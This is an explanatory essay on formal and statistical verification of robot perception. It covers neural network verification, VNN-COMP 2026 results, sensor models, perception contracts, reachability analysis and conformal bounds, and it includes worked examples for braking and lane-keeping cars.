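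The same reasoning works for a single distance, with readings of 2.00, 2.02 and 5.00 metres and *c* = 0.1. An estimate of 2.01 has a total penalty of 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0102. Any estimate near 5.00 has a total of at least 0.02, because the other two readings each add the full 0.01. For any other estimate, the third reading adds 0.01 and the first two add at least 0.0002 together. So 2.01 is certainly the best estimate.

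If two of the three beams bounce off a mirror and the readings are 2.00, 5.00 and 5.02, the best-fitting answer is 5.01. Its certificate is equally valid, but the answer is wrong by three metres. The certificate shows only that the answer fits the readings best under the chosen measure, not that most of the readings come from the nearest wall.

In practice, wrong matches often disagree with each other, which makes these methods very effective. Yang, Shi and Carlone report in *TEASER* (2020) that their method for aligning two clouds of points can tolerate more than 99% wrong matches when the object's size is known. Carlone's later *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* derives conditions on the matches that guarantee the estimate is close to the true pose. These are again theorems about the world, but a robot usually cannot tell from the scan alone whether enough of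 its matches are correct.

Certification has a practical advantage over proving the code, because only the check on the pose-finding program's answer has to be right. The program itself can be long and full of shortcuts. The Simplex method has the same advantage, but it checks a command instead of an estimate.

### Bounding the output of a neural network

A trained network is also a formula, though usually a very long one. A tool can therefore calculate with it without knowing what the numbers mean. The usual question is whether an output can pass some limit while the inputs stay within given ranges. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1:

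*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

ReLU(*z*), the larger of *z* and 0, is the most common non-linear step in the networks that researchers verify. Suppose *y* must never exceed 3.

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes ranges through the network one step at a time. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 2, and *y* is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method bounds *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately even though both depend on *x*₂. For *y* to reach 4, *x*₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

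Linear bound propagation keeps track of the inputs. When *z* lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(*z*) is never above the straight line *z*/2 + 1. Using this line for both hidden units gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The *x*₂ terms cancel, and the requirement is proved. But the method would fail for a stricter limit, such as 2.5.

To get an exact answer, a tool can split the problem according to which units are active, meaning that their input is positive. Within each case, ReLU is just *z* or 0, so the whole network becomes an ordinary linear formula:

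| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Formula for *y* | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2.

Branch-and-bound combines splitting with bounds that are quick to compute, so the tool often doesn't have to examine every case. To prove *y* ≤ 2.5, it might first split on *h*₁. If *h*₁ is inactive, *y* equals *h*₂, which is at most 2, so that branch is proved. If *h*₁ is active, the linear bound is still 3, so the tool splits again on *h*₂ and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of four. Tools usually look for a counterexample as well, so a query ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

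In the worst case, each unit doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast.

The reason comes from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. For *x* between 0 and 1, the expression *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is zero only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out the values in between. A network that adds up all these outputs can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every 3-SAT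 puzzle quickly. A network trained on photographs may be much easier to verify than this one, but the result explains why tools cannot guarantee an answer in a reasonable time.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare these tools each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round. Its main track had 3,373 time-limited queries about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

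Results for individual benchmarks vary more. The table gives those of α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Distance to a car in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 20 of 21 | 8 | 12 |
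| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 152 of 180 | 25 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much the tools have improved. In 2017, these queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them with a time limit of about two minutes per query.

The overall figure of 94% does not measure how many real images a network handles safely, because the organisers of several benchmarks filtered out easy cases or chose a mixture of easy and hard ones. Nearly a third of the queries also concern small sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs. On a new set of 60 queries selected partly for difficulty, the winner settled 38.

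The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because verifying a huge network against changes to one pixel can be easier than verifying a smaller network against changes to every pixel. The VGGNet-16 queries range from one changed pixel to all of them. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have only about 70,000 parameters because their designers deliberately kept them small.

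One benchmark in the main track tests object detection, using a version of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller main network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. It requires that, for any small change to the image, at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. A detector could meet this requirement and still report objects that do not exist. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* mentions work that verified segmentation networks on sonar images for an underwater robot that follows pipes and cables.

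Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their answers are wrong. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and settled 3,108 queries, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. To catch errors, the competition includes 100 queries built from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, and another set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

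Rounding also causes trouble here. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples from the previous round that worked on one computer but not on another. The network's output was so close to the limit that a difference in rounding moved it across. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, so a proof may not quite apply to the network as it runs on the robot. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is one of the tools that account for rounding, at least when it runs on an ordinary processor.

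### A stable answer can be wrong

Most of the competition's image queries concern local robustness. To prove it, a tool bounds the difference between the expected class's score and each other class's score. If every difference stays positive for all images within the chosen distance of the original, the network's answer cannot change.

Since a wrong answer can be stable too, researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved the answer stable. Ladner and colleagues give figures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for networks trained to make such proofs easier. One network has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each pixel value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 has an ordinary accuracy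 of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

Certified accuracy removes the simplest objection to local robustness, because each test image has a correct label to check the output against. But the proofs cover only those images and others very close to them. If a moving car photographs the same sign twice, a second apart, many pixels may differ by far more than 8, so a proof about one photograph often does not apply to the other.

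One of the competition's traffic-sign networks recognises 96.5% of German signs, but only 81.5% of Chinese signs from the classes that the two countries share. Its robustness queries start from three German images. Even if a tool proved every query, the network would still misread nearly one in five of the Chinese signs.

### Changing the picture

Researchers have tried to define the set of images by physical causes instead of pixel distance, to get closer to what a robot will encounter. An early attempt, *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018), notes that pixel distance often doesn't match what people see. In its example, a brightened copy of a handwritten digit is at a distance of 17.16 from the original, while a copy with random noise is at 16.02. People would easily read the brightened copy, but the noisy one is less clear. Any distance limit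 wide enough to include the brightened copy must also include the noisy one.

They therefore defined robustness in terms of transformations. For brightness and contrast, each pixel value *p* becomes *αp* + *β*, with the same *α* and *β* for the whole picture. Other transformations shift or enlarge the picture. A network is robust if its answer stays the same for every setting of the parameters within a stated range.

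Kouvaros and Lomuscio turn the transformation into extra layers in front of the network, so the inputs to the combined network are *α* and *β* instead of hundreds of pixels. They then translate the problem into linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, and a standard solver searches for values of *α* and *β* that change the network's answer. The method is complete, which means it will find such values if they exist, given enough time. Fulton and colleagues cite a related approach for self-driving cars, in which researchers checked how a steering network responds when the picture rotates.

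These proofs cover large and realistic changes, but they treat the scene as a flat picture. The brightness formula may fit a cloud that darkens the whole view, but not a tree's shadow across half a sign. Shifting the picture sideways also cannot reproduce the effect of moving the camera sideways, because nearby objects then shift more than distant ones, and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car may come into view.

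### Modelling the camera

Geometry can describe what a moving camera sees if the scene is simple enough. In the pinhole model, a point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *fX*/*Z* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, a runway 45 metres wide is 45 pixels across from 1,000 metres away and 50 pixels across from 900. From any distance in between, its width lies between 45 and 50 pixels, so two numbers bound the runway's width in infinitely many images.

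Santa Cruz and Shoukry used this idea in *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a framework for verifying neural networks that land aircraft using a camera. They converted a geometric model of the camera into a neural network, setting its weights by hand, and connected it to the landing network. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and orientation as input and produces a control command, so ordinary verifiers can analyse it. The camera model generates the runway images, so nobody has to define the set of all such images separately.

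The proof assumes that the real image matches the geometric one. This is a reasonable approximation for a runway with clear markings and known dimensions, but fog, worn paint or a truck on the runway would make the assumption false. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have built detailed models mainly for cameras used to follow a road, and a few for aircraft landing cameras and laser scanners on racing cars. They consider such models hard to extend to visually complex scenes.

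### Generating the images

A generative network can draw scenes that are too complicated for a geometric formula. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a generator trained to produce camera images of a car ahead from the distance to the car and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks whether, for all inputs in a small range, the estimate stays within a slightly larger range around the input distance.

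This is the formal perception specification with a trained generator as the sensor model. Tools can handle it at a modest scale, with images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. As the table above shows, the best tool proved the property in eight cases and refuted it in twelve. Refutations are also useful because they give engineers a specific image on which the estimate is wrong.

Another benchmark uses the same idea for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using a camera. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that vary the surroundings. The controller works on images of 8 by 16 pixels, so four inputs replace 128, which makes the search much smaller. But the proof covers only the kinds of variation that the generator can produce from those two numbers.

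A more serious assumption is that the generator's images match the distances it is given. Suppose it produces an image of a car 12 metres away whenever the input distance is 15 metres, and the second network estimates 15 metres from that image. The proof succeeds, but on a real road the network would overestimate the distance to a car 12 metres away by three metres. In the VNN-COMP benchmark, the two networks also trained together on the same kind of images, so they could easily share such a mistake. An engineer can look for it by comparing generated images with real ones, but that is testing and can only cover a sample.

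### Rendering a known place from many positions

If the robot will work in one particular building, engineers can scan it and generate images from the scan. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP does this with dense 3D point clouds of indoor scenes. Networks have to recognise which of 20 kinds of object is in view while the camera moves slightly. For each small range of camera positions, the benchmark gives the lowest and highest value that every pixel can take, and the verifier checks all images between those limits.

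The ranges are tiny, typically a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. An engineer would need about 50,000 such proofs to cover one metre of forward travel, and more to cover turns and sideways movement. The ranges are this small partly because edges in an image change abruptly. As the camera moves, a pixel on the border between a white wall and a black chair can switch from one to the other, so the limits on its value must include every shade of grey. The limits also treat pixels as independent, so they allow combinations that no camera position would produce.

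*Abstract Rendering* (2025), by Li, Ji and colleagues, presents a more general way to calculate such limits. It works on scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are fuzzy, partly transparent blobs that software fits to photographs of a real place. An ordinary renderer projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends their colours. The new method replaces these steps with versions that work on a whole range of camera positions at once, using linear bounds like those in network verification. The resulting set of images contains every view from that range.

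Sorting the blobs by distance is one of the hard steps. Suppose a white blob that blocks half the light is in front of a solid black one. The pixel is then half white, with a value of 0.5. If the black blob is in front, the value is 0. When the range of camera positions is wide enough for either blob to be nearer, the method has to allow for both orders, so the pixel's range must include everything from 0 to 0.5. Wider camera ranges therefore tend to produce looser limits on pixel values, which make the later proof about the network harder.

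The implementation can handle scenes with up to 750,000 blobs, which is enough for more than toy scenes. It can also include changes to the scene, such as moving an object. An engineer could pass the resulting set of images to a verifier and prove that a network recognises a particular doorway from every position in a small region of a particular corridor. The proof would cover all camera movement within that region, provided that the blobs reproduce the corridor accurately and the lighting stays as it was in the photographs. If somebody later puts up a shelf, the proof remains valid for the scanned scene but does not cover images that contain the shelf.

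## Proofs about the whole robot with bounded perception error

A robot that misplaces a doorway by five centimetres may still drive through it without touching the frame. For many tasks, perception only has to be accurate enough for the controller that uses it. Engineers can therefore work out how much perception error the robot tolerates, prove that it stays safe within that bound, and then check whether the perception software meets it. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with an imprecise speedometer. If the reading is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 below the speed limit.

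### A car that misjudges distance

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. It decelerates at 5 metres per second squared when braking, and the brakes act 0.2 seconds after the measured distance reaches a threshold. The car covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres during the delay and 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking, so it needs 12 metres to stop.

With perfect perception, the engineer could set the threshold at 12 metres. If perception can overestimate the distance by up to 1.5 metres, a threshold of 13.5 metres is safe. As long as the measured distance is above 13.5 metres, the true distance is above 12, so the car still has at least 12 metres left when the measurement first drops to 13.5 or less.

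An underestimate only makes the car brake early. If the engineer also limits underestimates to 1.5 metres, the car never starts braking more than 15 metres from the obstacle.

The accuracy the car needs depends on its distance from the obstacle. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, an estimate of 100 does no harm, because the car should keep driving either way. The measurement only has to fall to 13.5 metres or less by the time the true distance is 12. The margin also depends on speed and on the kind of error. At 20 metres per second the same car needs 44 metres to stop, and if perception can overestimate by 10%, the braking threshold has to be 48.4 metres.

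### The two conditions in a perception contract

A perception contract specifies which estimates are acceptable in each physical situation. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, and later researchers define it in slightly different ways. A common form uses these ingredients:

- *x* is the true state, such as the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle.
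- *C* is the set of conditions to cover, such as lighting and weather, and *c* is one of them.
- *p*(*x*, *c*) is the estimate that the camera and the perception software produce together.
- *next*(*x*, *z*) is the state one cycle later if the controller acts on the estimate *z*.
- *I* is a set of safe states that includes every starting state.

The contract *M* assigns a set of acceptable estimates *M*(*x*) to each state. For the braking car, *M*(*x*) contains every estimate up to 1.5 metres above the true distance. Two conditions have to hold:

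- **Closed-loop safety:** for every *x* in *I* and every *z* in *M*(*x*), *next*(*x*, *z*) is in *I*.
- **Conformance:** for every *x* in *I* and every *c* in *C*, *p*(*x*, *c*) is in *M*(*x*).

Together they make *I* an invariant, so the robot never leaves it. In each cycle, conformance guarantees that the estimate is acceptable, and closed-loop safety then keeps the next state in *I*.

"Closed loop" means the analysis covers perception, control and the physical robot together, with each affecting the next step. The closed-loop condition involves only ordinary quantities such as distances and speeds, so the methods that work for planners and controllers apply to it. But it assumes that *next* covers how the robot really moves, including on a wet road.

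Images enter the proof only through the condition that the perception software conforms to its contract. Astorga and colleagues state that nobody can prove this condition formally, since cameras have no exact sensor model. In the simplest contracts, the estimate is the true value plus an error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that an engineer then has to bound only the error, rather than model everything the perception software does.

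### Obstacles that perception misses

Suppose the car's detector misses a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. It produces no distance, so there is no error to compare with the 1.5-metre bound. If the software represents an empty road as plus infinity, as ROS scans do, the error is infinite. If the detector instead reports the distance to a parked van 70 metres away, the error is 58 metres. In each case conformance fails, and the safety theorem no longer applies.

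A larger bound would not help. To cover any missed obstacle within a 100-metre sensor range, the engineer would have to allow an overestimate of nearly 100 metres, and the car would then brake on an empty road.

Error statistics can also hide missed obstacles. A detector tested on 1,000 images, each showing one car, might find 990 of the cars and estimate the distance to each within a bound of 1.5 metres. Its 990 distance errors would all be within the bound, but they would leave out the ten cars it missed.

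Such contracts therefore suit quantities that always exist. A car on a marked road always has some distance to the centre of its lane, so even a very bad estimate has a finite error. Most published studies concern tasks that rely on quantities like this, including following lanes, crop rows and runways.

### Reachability analysis

Engineers often prove closed-loop safety by reachability analysis, which calculates every state the robot could reach under any permitted error.

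For example, let *y* be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, positive to the left and negative to the right. In each cycle, the controller moves the car back toward the centre by half the measured distance. If the measurement is off by at most *e*, the new distance from the centre is at most (|*y*| + *e*)/2.

Suppose the car starts within 1 metre of the centre and *e* is 0.2. After one cycle it is within 0.6 metres, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, with the bound approaching 0.2. If the car would leave its lane at 1.2 metres from the centre, this proves that it never leaves. The same formula gives the largest tolerable error. A car within 1.2 metres of the centre is certain to stay within that distance as long as *e* is no more than 1.2.

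The calculation can also start from failure and work backwards. If *e* is 1.5, the worst error can push the car out of its lane within one cycle from any position more than 0.9 metres from the centre. Within two cycles, it can do so from any position more than 0.3 metres from the centre, and within three, from every position. The backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which errors can cause a failure within a given time. States outside it are safe for that time.

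With several variables, reachable sets can have complicated shapes, and many tools enclose them in simpler ones such as boxes. The extra space accumulates with each step. If a square set of positions turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it has twice the area. Eight such turns return the original set to its starting position, but a tool that draws a new square after each turn ends up with 256 times the area. This growth, called the wrapping effect, can make a safe robot look unsafe.

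Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids these boxes. It covers the possible states with a grid and calculates how close the robot would come to failure from each grid point under the worst sequence of errors. A positive result means the robot stays clear of failure. The grid grows quickly as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, three variables require a million points and four require 100 million.

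### A taxiing aircraft and a rover in the dark

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to robots with imperfect perception. In its framework, RoVer-CoRe, the controller and the perception software form one fixed system, and an opponent chooses that system's errors.

In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a simple formula with two adjustable gains turns these estimates into a steering command. The analysis covers 20 seconds of taxiing, and each run takes at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

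Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from test images made with the X-Plane flight simulator. They started with bounds that covered only some of the observed errors and widened them step by step. An aircraft starting on the centreline was provably safe with bounds covering up to 99.68% of the errors, but not with bounds covering 99.7%.

Conformance was therefore fitted to samples here, and the guarantee excludes the largest 0.32% of the observed errors, although they come from the same simulator as the rest. This small change in coverage determined the result because the rarest errors are also the largest.

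The analysis also helped identify a better controller. Some other pairs of gains kept the aircraft safe at 99.7%. If the gain on sideways position was too high, the aircraft overcorrected when the network misjudged its position. If the gain on heading was too high, an error in the estimated heading could make the aircraft drift off the runway while its measured heading looked correct.

The second case study is a lunar rover that estimates its movement from camera images at night. Lin and colleagues assume that the error in each position coordinate grows by at most 0.1 metres per second in the dark, and the heading error by at most 0.02 radians per second. Switching on the headlights resets both errors to zero but uses a lot of energy. The verifier α,β-CROWN bounded the commands that a neural-network controller could give for any error within these limits, and the reachability calculation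 found the states from which the rover might hit an obstacle.

From this, the researchers calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and switched on the lights only when necessary. Random simulation missed many unsafe states that the analysis found, even with 10,000 runs from each grid point.

For the rover, conformance is an assumption, since the growth rates do not come from measurements. The obstacles are also at known positions on the map, and only the rover's position and heading are uncertain. Lin and colleagues argue that an engineer can always make the bounds large enough to contain every error that occurs in use, though this makes the results more cautious. This is reasonable for an error in the rover's position, but larger bounds would not cover a rock missing from the map.

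In a simpler test with one obstacle, NNV, a tool that encloses reachable sets in simple shapes, produced a set of possibly unsafe states 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Better reachability analysis can therefore prove more robots safe for the same error bound, but it provides no evidence that the bound is right.

### Deriving the acceptable error from the controller

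Lin and colleagues begin with an error bound and ask whether the robot is safe. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues instead calculate which estimates would be safe and then measure how often the perception software produces them.

Their main example is a simulated electric car that drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a neural network, finds the lane markings in camera images, and further software calculates the car's distance from the centre and its heading. The method has four steps:

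1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells. The finest division has 160.
2. In each cell, use sample images to find the typical bias of the estimates. LaneNet's average estimate often differed from the true value.
3. Around this typical estimate, find the largest circle that contains no estimate leading to an unsafe action. "Unsafe" here means that the car would end up further from the ideal position and heading than before.
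4. Replace the vision software with a component that can return any estimate inside the circle, and check the controller's C code with CBMC, a bounded model checker.

The last step also checks details that the mathematical model leaves out, such as how the C code avoids dividing by zero when it calculates an angle.

The replacement component is safe by construction, but the real software may produce estimates outside the circles. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often its estimates fell inside them, using at least 300 simulated images per cell from roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of the estimates were inside.

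The worst cells included those in which the car was almost centred. If a car is one centimetre left of the centre and the software places it one centimetre to the right, the controller steers further left and the error grows. This violates the strict requirement, although the car is in no danger. Requiring only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit removed the problem near the centre, but not in the dangerous cells where the car was close to the edge of its lane and pointing outwards.

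Hsieh and colleagues found much the same pattern for a robot that drives between rows of corn. Both studies estimated conformance from samples, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as probabilities of safe driving, because they sampled positions and conditions uniformly, whereas a real car spends most of its time near the centre of its lane.

### Learning a contract from images

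A circle is easy to understand but often excludes safe estimates. Astorga and colleagues therefore let the contract take more complicated shapes. Their tool builds decision trees that compare combinations of the true and estimated values with thresholds. They doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, because the errors a trained network will make in each situation are hard to predict.

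The tool learns a contract by repeated correction. A learning program proposes a contract that includes every safe estimate from the sample images. An optimisation solver then searches for an estimate that the contract allows but that would lead to an unsafe action. If the solver finds one, the learning program proposes a new contract that excludes that estimate.

For the lane-keeping car, the researchers used 24,144 simulated images and divided the states into 40 regions. With the relaxed safety requirement, the tool found contracts for 33 to 40 regions, depending on the contract's form and whether the car's speed was fixed. They also compared one version with the earlier circles at a fixed speed. In the table, a "safe region" is one where every sample estimate led to a safe action.

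| | Circles | Learned contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 93.7 s |
| Safe sample estimates included, safe regions | 94.7% | 100% |
| Safe sample estimates included, other regions | 50.9% | 100% |

The closed-loop proofs are also incomplete. The solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes reported false counterexamples. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract when the solver found no real counterexamples, which they acknowledge falls short of a proof.

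They checked conformance only by sampling. On new images from 800 simulated drives, the contracts correctly separated safe from unsafe estimates more than 99.8% of the time in the safe regions. In the other regions, the figure was 80% or 89%, depending on the form of the contract.

Checking a perception estimate against a contract can reveal a dangerous error even when the car behaves safely. In one test image, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, but the vision software detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one. At low speed the resulting action was safe, so a check of the car's movement would have found no fault. The estimate still violated the contract, and the same mistake would have been unsafe at higher speed. Checking the contract requires the car's true position, so engineers can do it only where they can measure that position independently.

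### Correcting estimates while the car drives

On an ordinary road, the car has only the estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes inverting the contract so that it gives the possible error for each estimate. In the braking example, a measured 13.5 metres could mean a true distance of 12, so a cautious controller would act as if the distance were 12.

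*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They trained a network on about 5,000 pairs of estimated and true states to produce a set of possible true states for each new estimate. The car then acts on the riskiest state in the set.

Their theorem guarantees safety if the set always contains the true state and an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is plausible for braking, since a car that can stop in 12 metres can also stop in 15. It is less obvious for steering, because a correction that suits a car near the left edge of its lane could push one near the right edge off the road. The researchers chose the weights in their measure of risk by trial and error.

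The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the object detector YOLO and the lane detector LaneNet, it was safe in nine, all in clear weather, and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the average time to finish by 2.8%.

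Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to imperfect conformance, since the learned set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time on test data. The failures are unusually direct evidence of the risk when a contract is only fitted to samples, because the safety theorem gave no protection where the fit was wrong.

The correction's success also depended heavily on the controller. It worked in all 15 previously unsafe scenarios with the simplest steering method, but in only 6 of 15 with another. In one bad-weather scene, YOLO failed to detect the vehicle ahead, so the correction had no distance estimate to use.

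### Replacing the camera with a model

Some researchers try to calculate the possible estimates instead of sampling them. They put a model of the camera into the closed loop, so a verifier can follow each position through the image, the network and the controller to the next position. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes images by geometric changes, such as those caused by movement, and proves that the calculated sets contain every state the system can reach. This approach proves conformance for the modelled images, but not for those from a real camera.

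A trained image generator can represent more complicated scenes, but the extra inputs that vary the surroundings, as in the taxiway generator, make closed-loop verification harder. These random inputs have no physical meaning, so researchers have to guess their range, and they usually choose a wide one to be safe. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), the verifier then has to cover far more images than the real system would produce, and the reachable sets become far too large. The paper instead proposes a camera model without these inputs.

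*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the random inputs and works on small groups of starting states. For each group, a program first searches for a simulated run that fails. The method then uses reachability calculations to try to prove the group safe, dividing the group further if necessary. The bounds are mathematically sound, but only for the learned model that stands in for the camera and perception software.

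### Has the difficulty only moved?

Critics can object that a perception contract hides the original problem in the conformance condition. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, who developed the method, concede much of this. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, a 2021 version of their work, says that the problem of verifying the network is "now shifted" to proving that the simpler component covers the network's behaviour. They collected statistical evidence instead of attempting that proof.

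Hsieh (2023) gives the best reply in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks, is a 1 followed by about 362,000 zeros. But if an engineer treats the camera and the network as a single component, its input is the car's true position and its output is an estimate of that position. The specification then relates a few numbers, and the engineer can check in every test whether the estimate is within 1.5 metres of the true position.

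The contract is also specific to a task, so engineers can concentrate their tests where the controller needs accuracy. A failed test can help define the operating conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft landing and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its method narrows the conditions until the contract supports a safety proof, and can identify conditions that may make the flight unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to find the range of lighting in which a landing system reliably converges on its intended path.

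This reply is partly convincing, because an engineer who knows that a car can tolerate an error of 1.5 metres has a much better target for testing than "detect the lane correctly". But conformance still has to hold for every kind of weather and road surface in *C*, and no finite set of images covers them all. Sampling can instead support a probabilistic claim, as in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), provided the samples resemble the conditions in use.

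The reply is weaker when perception has to detect whether an object is present. Quanta Magazine quotes Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, which has worked with Mitra's group, on the two main tasks in landing an aircraft: aligning it with the runway and making sure the runway is clear. Engineers can bound and test misalignment because it is a number. That bound doesn't cover a missed truck on the runway, since the software can miss the truck and still estimate the aircraft's alignment to the centimetre.

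## Statistical bounds on perception error

Engineers who cannot prove that perception software meets an error bound can still measure how often it does. To do this, they need held-out data, which consists of sensor readings not used to train the network, each paired with the true value. From this data they can calculate a bound and a guaranteed probability that the next error will stay within it.

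### Split conformal prediction

The usual method is split conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed. Suppose an engineer runs the network on 99 held-out images of cars at known distances and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The 95th smallest error is the bound, and the error on the next image will be within it with a probability of at least 95%.

This is because the next error brings the list to 100, and if all 100 errors arose in the same way, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only if it lands in one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5%.

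In general, with *N* calibration errors and a permitted failure probability *α*, the bound is the *k*th smallest error, where

*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

If *k* is larger than *N*, the data support no finite bound. The engineer therefore needs at least 1/*α* − 1 calibration errors, which is 19 for 95% coverage.

The argument assumes only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared was equally likely. It uses no facts about the network, the camera or the typical size of the errors. Errors on independent samples from the same conditions are exchangeable, but errors on successive frames from one drive, followed by a frame from another drive, generally are not.

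### What the 95% averages over

If the 99 calibration images happen to be easy ones, the bound will be too small. Across many calibration sets, the true coverage averages 95%, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version of the method for independent samples, which also limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the bound too small. To be 95% sure that the coverage is at least 95%, the engineer would have to use the 98th smallest of the 99 errors as the bound.

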